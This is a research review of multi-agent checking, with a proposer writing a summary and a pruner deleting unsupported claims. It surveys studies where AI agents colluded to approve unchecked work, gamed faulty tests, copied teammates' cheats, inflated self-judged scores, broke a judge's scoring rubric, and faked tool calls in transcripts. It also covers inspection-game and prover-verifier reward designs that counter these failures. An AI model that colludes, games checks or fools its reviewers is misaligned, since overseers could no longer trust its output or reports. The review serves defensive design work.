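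Replacing one of the agents only partly helped. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer rejected unsupported work every time, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unsupported work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept it as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer was a different model.

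Agents seem to keep colluding because they remember earlier episodes. In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono limited the agents' memory after the reward stopped. Agents with their full history colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Those that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five, and those that remembered only the last two stopped immediately. A pruner that starts each document with no memory of earlier ones should therefore be much less prone to this drift, although it would also lose anything useful it had learned.

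Making it possible to follow the rule also worked. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, the partners read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Luo and colleagues' agents often accepted work without the log even when the log would have fitted, so the key is probably getting the evidence to the reviewer.

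The agents' relaxed standard for accepting work also did not extend to lying for a partner. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the full log, and a truthful "no" took 10 points from the partner. The agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without a log, but all 60 answers were truthful. Asking a pruner what evidence it received may therefore expose the problem.

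Cahyono may overstate how persistent collusion is, because the study includes only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

### When the writer learns what the judge likes

Drift can also appear in the text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both the author and the judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author revised it. Human readers scored the same essays by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

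With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the readers' scores, which fell after the last revision. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the readers', so the inflation seems to have come from the shared history. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. The study used only 23 original essays and models that are now old, but its results support giving the pruner a different context from the proposer's.

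In a more recent test, Zhou (2026, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*) trained a model on its own verdicts instead of just showing it comments, and compared those verdicts with correct answers instead of human ratings. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was then trained to produce more of the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

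Judges from other companies also accepted more wrong answers after this training. For a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had to agree unanimously, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 65%. Using a different company's model as the pruner to avoid shared blind spots may therefore not be enough if the proposer keeps optimising for approval.

The same thing can happen without training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and had a judge pick the one it judged best. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed hidden tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16. The pass rate barely changed, from 27% to 29%. A system that redrafts a summary until the pruner approves it selects drafts in the same way.

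Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the writer's. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. A similar method did little for Jin and colleagues' models, which mostly repeated their own mistakes on medical images. The results probably differ because of how well each judge could do the task. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the maths problems, while the writer, which had to answer without reasoning, got only about 20% right. In Zhou's coding test, writing a solution first made the smallest judge worse at judging, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

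Zhou's main result also depends on a weak writer. When the writer could reason before answering, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. Like majority voting, the remedy is hard to apply to summaries because two good summaries rarely match.

Academic reviewing provides some evidence on longer texts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that cosmetic rewriting, at a cost of about $0.25 a paper, raised AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. AI reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human reviewers' scores (0.15). However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found little sign that agents especially favoured their own papers. Across 117 papers, reviewers differed mostly in how strict they were overall. Replacing a lenient pruner with another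 model may therefore change how much gets deleted without making the judgements more accurate.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this kind of optimisation in practice. One model, the optimiser, rewrote the instructions of another, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The system kept any change that brought the ratings closer to the reference scores. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken instructions. In another case, a wrong reference label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

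At every iteration, Wahi now restarts the agents that diagnose failures, write changes and grade them, partly to prevent drift. The writing agent still remembers the grader's objections while it retries a rejected change, and Wahi acknowledges that this can teach it to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. It gets at most three attempts, and automatic checks can overrule the grader's approval. Wahi doesn't compare this design with one in which the agents keep their memory, so the claimed benefit of restarting them rests on Wahi's judgement as a practitioner.

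Repeated rewriting can damage a document even when no judge reviews the work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 editing interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, and they accumulated. A delete-only pruner can still lose good content over repeated passes, but it can't insert a wrong figure.

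### Cheating that spreads after rejection

In larger teams, agents can also copy bad work from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the test. Agents cheated by passing the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognised its input, which the instructions forbade. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

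When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Agents often copied a cheat even when it was marked as bad. In one experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated.

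Two explanations are plausible, and both probably play a part. An "accepted" label works as permission, so it made copying more common. But the record also shows an agent a working method it might not have thought of, and a "rejected" label doesn't remove that method. If the same applies to text, a pruner that strikes out a claim but leaves it visible in a shared draft may still pass it on to the next writer. Deleting the claim from the shared record as well would be safer, though Vaid lists this as a question for future research.

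Agents also cheated more when they were told how acceptance works. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a related experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second warning from another honest agent. A note in the record itself had almost no effect.

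Memory again affected cheating when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so it is uncertain how readily unsupported claims or unrequested additions would spread the same way.

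### When nobody checks the whole

A team may also let errors through because each agent looks only at its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) call this *diffusion of responsibility* in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Either one agent did all the work or a manager divided it among eight coders.

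The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The shortfall was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team in several ways. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team did, averaged across the models, and how much of that gain disappears after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

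| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both the document and the lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, but was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. Reviewing each coder's work before it was added to the program did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager. This was true even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

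The adjusted figures are less certain than the gains because another model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. Catching more cases also isn't always better, since a program that treated everyone would catch them all at great expense. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to match the range of choices a single agent made, and the team with both the document and the lead came close to the cautious end of that range.

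A pruner that reviews each section separately may leave the same gap. If one section of the bridge report says that inspectors couldn't reach the south span, and another says that the whole bridge is sound, each could pass its own check. Someone with the authority to delete from any section has to read the whole finished text.

The evidence was weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 3 to 17 points, and having both the document and the lead again helped most reliably. But Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on this one, and testing, finding and fixing explained part of the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

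## Payoffs that keep the two agents opposed

A designer can put two agents at odds by telling them to disagree or by rewarding them for different things. Instructions alone don't reliably keep them opposed. With no penalty for giving in, many agents in the debate method CFMAD abandoned the positions they were told to defend, and Qiu and Gill's critic dropped its objection to a real bug.

*Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (2026) also sets two models against each other through instructions rather than training. The paper, which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of withdrawn drugs, states that this setup provides no formal guarantee, because the prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss errors or reject sound answers.

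Rewards have a more lasting effect when they are used in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it more often does whatever earned a reward, and the model keeps that tendency in later conversations. But points can change behaviour even without training. The agents in the peer-verification game only read about their points in the conversation, yet they learned to approve work they hadn't checked.

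### Who gets paid, and for what

A reward scheme determines whether the agents gain together or at each other's expense, and what they must do to be rewarded. The table applies four kinds of reward to the bridge summary. These kinds can overlap; the peer-verification game, for example, has a shared reward that depends on outcomes.

| Reward | Example | How to score well without doing the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
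| Shared | Both agents gain a point if the pruner finds no fault | The proposer writes very little, or the pruner stops looking |
| Zero-sum | The pruner gains a point for each deletion and the proposer loses one | The pruner deletes everything |
| Outcome-based | The pruner gains a point if its verdict later proves right | The pruner keeps everything, provided most claims are true |
| Evidence-based | The pruner gains a point for keeping a claim only if it can quote support from the inspection report | The pruner quotes a passage that merely looks relevant |

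A zero-sum reward is safer if it distinguishes good deletions from bad ones. Suppose the pruner gains a point for deleting an unsupported claim and loses one for deleting a supported claim. In the bridge draft, which has 3 unsupported claims and 9 supported ones, deleting everything scores −6, while deleting only the unsupported claims scores 3. But computing this reward requires knowing which claims are unsupported, which is the problem the pruner was meant to solve.

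### How a shared reward favours saying less

The Solver and the Checker in *MARCH* receive the same reward, which is 0 if every number in the answer matches and −1 otherwise, so they have no conflict of interest.

If an answer contains *n* numbers and each has an independent probability *q* of matching, the expected reward is

*qⁿ* − 1

With *q* = 0.95, the expected reward is −0.05 for an answer with one number, −0.23 for one with five, and −0.40 for one with ten. Applied literally, the rule gives an answer with no numbers the maximum reward of 0. The Solver therefore gains by dropping any number it isn't certain will match, however useful that number is.

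*MARCH* also tests a proportional reward, equal to minus the share of numbers that don't match. At *q* = 0.95, the expected reward is −0.05 for any number of claims, so dropping a typical claim gains nothing, although dropping an unusually risky one still helps. The proportional reward did worse on the benchmarks, averaging 55.5% with general training data and both agents in training, compared with 61.3% for the all-or-nothing reward. However, four of the seven benchmarks measure agreement with the source documents, the other three score answers to specific questions, and none counts the needed facts that a long answer leaves out.

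The choice of scale had an even larger effect than the choice of rule. Scoring success as 0 and failure as −1 gave an average of 59.1% with biomedical data, while scoring them as 1 and 0 gave 50.4%. The two scales differ only by a constant, so they rank all answers in the same order. The gap of almost nine points suggests that details of the training algorithm matter as much here as incentives do.

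The researchers checked whether the number of claims fell, and found that the claim splitter wrote gradually fewer questions on average during training. The decline was larger when both the Solver and the Checker were learning. Instructing the splitter to write at least a minimum number of questions, such as three, largely stopped the decline.

This measurement doesn't show whether the Solver wrote fewer numbers or the claim splitter, which runs on the same weights, generated questions about fewer of the numbers present. The minimum applies only to the claim splitter, so it doesn't directly stop the Solver from writing less.

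The experiments didn't measure vagueness. The claim splitter generates questions only about exact numbers, so a Solver that replaces "78% of patients" with "most patients" can't fail a check on that claim. The trained model did answer more of the multi-document questions correctly, which shows that it hadn't just stopped giving answers. But those questions have definite answers, and a summary gives a model many more chances to be vague. Counting the exact figures in answers before and after training, and how many of the needed ones remain, would show whether training made the model vaguer.

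### An inspection game

Opposed payoffs avoid the problem of two agents gaining together from silence, but they don't eliminate padding. An *inspection game*, a standard model in game theory, shows why. For each passage, the proposer decides whether to pad it with unrequested or unsupported content, and the pruner decides whether to check it. Neither sees the other's choice first. The letters below have new meanings:

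- The proposer gains *b* from padding that nobody notices and loses *l* if the pruner catches it. Honest writing earns 0.
- The pruner pays *k* to check a passage and gains *g* if it catches padding. Not checking earns 0.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the pruner always checks, the proposer stops padding. The pruner then has no reason to spend effort on checking, and once it stops, the proposer can pad again. In equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

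Let *x* be the share of passages that the proposer pads and *y* the share that the pruner checks. The pruner is indifferent when a check earns nothing on average, and the proposer is indifferent when padding does:

*x* × *g* − *k* = 0, so *x* = *k*/*g*

(1 − *y*) × *b* − *y* × *l* = 0, so *y* = *b*/(*b* + *l*)

With *k* = 1, *g* = 10, *b* = 1 and *l* = 4, the proposer pads 10% of passages and the pruner checks 20%. The table shows what happens when one payoff changes.

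| Payoffs | Passages padded | Passages checked | Padding that reaches the reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10% | 20% | 8% of passages |
| Penalty for padding *l* raised to 9 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Reward for a catch *g* raised to 20 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Cost of a check *k* halved | 5% | 20% | 4% |

A harsher penalty lowers the checking rate and leaves the padding rate unchanged, so slightly more padding reaches the reader. At first the proposer pads less, because at a 20% checking rate the expected payoff from padding falls to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. But the pruner then catches less and checks less often, until padding is worth trying again. To reduce padding, the designer has to change the pruner's payoffs so that it loses less by checking or gains more from each catch.

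This is a classical result. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives it for crime and policing, and notes that each player's equilibrium rate depends only on the other player's payoffs. Its formula for the inspection rate looks different because it subtracts the penalty from the criminal's gain. Its penalty therefore corresponds to *b* + *l*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a more general version, which also has a single equilibrium in which both players randomise.

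### When a harsher penalty does reduce padding

The result assumes that both players know all the payoffs and randomise rationally, that the proposer does better than honesty if its padding goes undetected and worse if it is caught, and that the pruner gains more from a catch than it loses by checking. It also assumes that a check always detects padding. If a check detects padding only with probability *s*, the padding rate rises to *k*/(*s* × *g*) and the checking rate to *b*/(*s* × (*b* + *l*)). For *s* = 0.7, these are about 14% and 29%. With these payoffs, a pruner that catches less than 20% of the padding it checks can't deter the proposer, even if it checks every passage.

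For software, the most important assumption is that the pruner chooses freely whether to check. A designer can instead program it to check a random 21% of passages and tell the proposer so. Padding then lowers the proposer's payoff on average, so a rational proposer stops. If *l* is 9 instead of 4, checking just over 10% is enough. With a fixed checking rate, then, a harsher penalty means fewer checks are needed to deter padding.

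Penalties also reduce padding if the pruner collects them. If the pruner's reward for a catch equals the proposer's loss *l*, the padding rate becomes *k*/*l*, which falls as the penalty rises. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a zero-sum version in which the inspector has a limited number of checks over several periods. For example, the proposer might write two passages and try to pad at most one, gaining 1 if undetected, while the pruner has one check. If both players know whether the check has been used, the rules imply a one-in-six chance of padding in the first passage when the penalty is 4, and one in eleven when it is 9.

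Another weakness of the payoffs in the main example is that the agents can gain by cooperating. If the proposer pads on purpose and the pruner catches it, the pruner nets 9 and the proposer loses 4, so together they gain 5. A single model playing both roles could learn to stage such catches if its training reward were the sum of the two payoffs. Staging brings no joint gain when *g* is no greater than *k* + *l*, which here requires a penalty of at least 9. The pair also gains 1 from undetected padding, unless the pruner loses at least that much for missing it.

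Language models may not behave like the players in this theory. Trained agents tend to repeat whatever worked recently, and in games of this kind they can circle around the equilibrium without settling on it. The equations are therefore more useful for finding bad incentives than for predicting how much a particular system will pad.

### Why outcome feedback favours blind acceptance

The inspection game assumes that the pruner is rewarded only when it catches a real problem. In the peer-verification game, an agent earns points when its verdict matches the truth, even if it has no evidence. Luo and colleagues show mathematically why this reward leads agents to approve without checking, and then train a model with a different one.

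Suppose the reviewer has no log and its partner's work is correct with probability *p*. A right verdict earns 10 points, so accepting has an expected value of 10*p* and rejecting 10(1 − *p*). Luo and colleagues' first proposition is that this feedback rewards acceptance without evidence whenever *p* is above one half. At 87%, the rate at which these agents solved their tasks, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

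The obvious fix is an extra penalty, *λ*, for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1, a wrong rejection −1 and a wrong acceptance −(1 + *λ*). The expected values are then

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting is better only if

*λ* > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

This is their second proposition. The penalty must exceed about 11 when *p* is 0.87, 36 when it is 0.95 and 196 when it is 0.99. A penalty set for today's agents will therefore be too small for better ones. Very large penalties also make training erratic, because a few rare errors dominate the reward.

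Accepting may often be the right choice when the partner is nearly always right. By the deletion threshold given earlier, a claim with an 87% chance of being true is worth keeping if a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good. This is a fair argument for running some systems without a reviewer, but it doesn't justify using a reviewer that accepts everything.

Luo and colleagues instead tie the reward to whether the full log arrived:

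| Situation | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1 whatever the value of *p*. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1, more than rejecting without evidence, so always rejecting isn't the best strategy when the log can be sent. The paper's third proposition states both results.

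The reward does not depend on *p* only while the log is missing. Once the log arrives, the reward depends on the outcome again, and a reviewer that accepts without reading the log has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, or 0.74 when *p* is 87%. Agents therefore have a strong reason to obtain the log but a much weaker one to read it.

### What the evidence-based reward changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, some with the message limit and some without. The agents still saw the original misleading feedback, and only the reward used to update the weights was new. A simple program counted the log as received if at least 99% of its 50-character pieces appeared verbatim in the partner's messages.

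The training also rewarded the steps that led to each verdict. A message earned the average of the rewards for both agents' verdicts, and a private note earned the reward for its writer's next verdict. Steps in an agent's own task earned 1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it wasn't. After four rounds of training, agents had 86.7% task success and 8.3% collusion with this task reward, compared with 80.8% and 25.0% without it.

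The table compares the fully trained model with the original on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log when it can't be sent | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |
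| Faulty work accepted when the log can't be sent | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Faulty work accepted when the log can be sent | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

The fall in collusion is far too large to be due to chance, and task success did not detectably change (95% interval for the difference: −5.2 to +4.0 points). Collusion also stayed low when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was halved or doubled. In those tests, the trained model colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model.

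The last two rows are less impressive. When the log couldn't be sent, the trained reviewers caught nearly all the faulty work by rejecting nearly everything, including about 164 of 174 correct pieces. The rule requires this, but a pruner with those rates would delete almost the whole text. When the log could be sent, the reviewers still accepted more than half of the faulty work, and their small improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. The training taught agents to insist on evidence, but there is little sign that they became better at judging it.

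The trained agent still usually insisted on the log when its partner was untrained. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. The untrained partner still accepted without it 69.0% of the time. Training only the pruner may therefore be enough, which would help when the proposer is someone else's model.

The trained agents also faced more pressure and resisted it much more often. They received feedback 164 times that a rejection was wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, because they rejected more. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. After writing such a note, the trained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

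All these results come from one environment, and the method needs a tamper-proof check on the evidence. Luo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A reward based on such transcripts would encourage forgery. They suggest cryptographically signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

For a text pruner, a program could check that every passage quoted in support of a claim appears word for word in the source. This would stop invented quotations, but a real passage may still fail to support the claim. Deciding whether it does takes judgement, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover rules that require judgement.

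### Training a checker against a deceptive writer

*Prover-verifier games* use opposed rewards to teach a checker to recognize good evidence. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a weak but trusted verifier with a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes/no question correctly. The prover earns one for getting the verifier to say yes, whether or not yes is right. Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. A proposer that tries to get the pruner to keep all its claims is in much the same position as the prover.

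The aim is a verifier that is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true case, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Anil and colleagues analyse eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. An equilibrium guarantees both properties only if the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the problem. The other orders go wrong in different ways:

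- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information against it.
- If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can choose the right answer for that one problem and never learn to check.
- If both choose at once and see the problem afterwards, reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover completely.

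A designer gets a similar advantage in the inspection game by fixing the checking rate in advance.

In one experiment, the verifier had to classify small images by the colour of a plus sign but could see only part of each image, and the prover told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover to fool it. The verifier still scored 0.99 to 1.0 on rejecting false cases, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0. Both accepted every true case. These scores are labelled precision in the results table but specificity, the share of false cases rejected, in its caption. Specificity makes more sense, since a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of zero.

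Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths. One large model played two provers, a helpful one that tried to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that tried to write convincing wrong ones. Each round had two stages:

1. A much smaller verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
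2. The provers learned to score well with the new verifier. If a solution scored above the average for its batch, the helpful prover earned that score when the solution was correct and lost it when it was wrong. For the sneaky prover it was the reverse. Any solution that scored below average earned −1.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the verifier became harder to fool. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, but that finding comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

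A prover trained only for correct answers reached higher accuracy, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping a model's solutions checkable a *legibility tax*. Pruning has a similar drawback if the proposer leaves out true claims because the pruner can't easily confirm them.

The relative size of the two models mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused both failures. If predictable mistakes were the cause of the second, that is another reason not to use one model as both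 proposer and pruner.

The form of the reward mattered too. Another version gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role, however convincing it was. With this reward, the sneaky prover didn't become consistently slower at fooling new verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. A pruner trained on obviously artificial errors could learn the same shortcut.

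This training needs problems with known answers, which are much rarer for summaries than for school maths. It also produces a verifier that scores whole solutions, and none of these experiments tested whether it could find the faulty line and delete it. The sneaky prover would still be useful, because its errors get harder to catch as the verifier improves. A designer could train a pruner on the sneaky prover's drafts and then pair it with an honest writer.

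*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's job. A fixed solver finds the answer, and a separate translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy didn't fall, and the researchers' own qualitative assessment found the solutions easier to follow. The researchers left tests with human readers to future work.

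### Paying the proposer for good content

Penalties for unsupported claims give a proposer a reason to write less, as in *MARCH*, so it also needs a reward for useful content. If the designer simply adds that reward to the penalty, good style may compensate for invention. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, instead pay for style only when a judge model finds no unsupported text:

- If the judge flags nothing, the answer earns 1 plus a score for the quality of its writing.
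- If the judge flags anything, the answer earns nothing for its writing and loses the flagged share of its length.

They compared this with three other rewards on Qwen3-4B. The first two result columns show how often the judge flagged an answer, and the last two are benchmark scores.

| Training | Summaries flagged | Answers to questions flagged | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
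| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Reward for faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Reward for writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Rewarding only faithfulness produced short, cautious answers, and rewarding only writing produced increasingly long ones. HARPO did about as well on faithfulness as the better of the two, and it wrote no worse than the untrained model.

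The condition on style may not explain all of the improvement. The averaged reward already ranks every faithful answer above every unfaithful one, because a faithful answer earns at least 0.5 and an unfaithful one earns less. The two schemes differ most when all of a model's attempts at a prompt are unfaithful, because averaging still favours the best-written one.

HARPO also trains mainly on creative writing first and on faithfulness later. When Yu and colleagues kept its reward but mixed the two kinds of data throughout, the judge flagged 4.1% of summaries, no better than with the averaged reward. The order of the training data may therefore matter more than the reward rule.

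The flagged rates are probably too low. The same judge supplied the training reward and measured the results, and on a separate human-labelled test it missed about 39% of summaries with unsupported content. A model trained against this judge's scores could learn to write the kinds of errors the judge misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) studies what happens when writers keep adapting to a defence that only punishes. In its simulations, a website owner uses an AI tool to rewrite pages so that an AI search engine will cite them more often. The search engine responds by warning about suspicious pages and ranking them lower. Over five rounds, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and invented details, and both the pages and the search engine's answers became worse than with no rewriting.

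Their alternative gives each page credit for facts that its original version supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. In an example about earbuds, battery life, sweat resistance and weight earn credit, but "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" do not. The search engine subtracts this credit, up to a cap, from the page's suspicion score and ranks pages by the result.

The main reported gain is hard to interpret. Let *g₀* be a page's visibility before rewriting, *gₐ* its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and *g_d* its visibility after rewriting with the defence. Xu and colleagues add the share of visibility that the defence removes to the owner's gain over the original page:

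(*gₐ* − *g_d*)/*gₐ* + (*g_d* − *g₀*)/*g₀* = *g_d* × (1/*g₀* − 1/*gₐ*)

For any rewrite that raises visibility, this total is highest when the defence removes nothing. The method's average lead of 12.1 points over the best alternative is therefore weak evidence of how well it defends. Model ratings of the pages and answers are better evidence, and they show smaller gains. On shopping queries, the rating for factual accuracy was 0.820 with the new method, 0.778 with warnings alone and 0.788 with the best alternative. Ratings of the final answers rose only from 0.506 to 0.520.

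The reasoning behind the method is still sound, and it applies to the inspection game. Suppose space is limited, so that padding takes the place of a supported fact, and each supported fact earns the proposer *a*. The pruner now needs to check only (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *l*) of passages to deter padding. The equilibrium padding rate stays at *k*/*g* as long as *a* is below *b*, but once *a* exceeds *b*, the proposer does better not to pad, even if nobody checks. Rewarding supported facts could therefore end padding if the reward exceeds the gain from padding, but a smaller reward may achieve very little.

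Someone still has to confirm that the facts are supported, and the choice of source is critical. In one test, Xu and colleagues let the website owner create a second page supporting the invented claims. When the search engine checked the claims against that page instead of the original, it missed a substantial share of the fabrications. A pruner that accepts sources written or chosen by the proposer would be vulnerable to the same trick.
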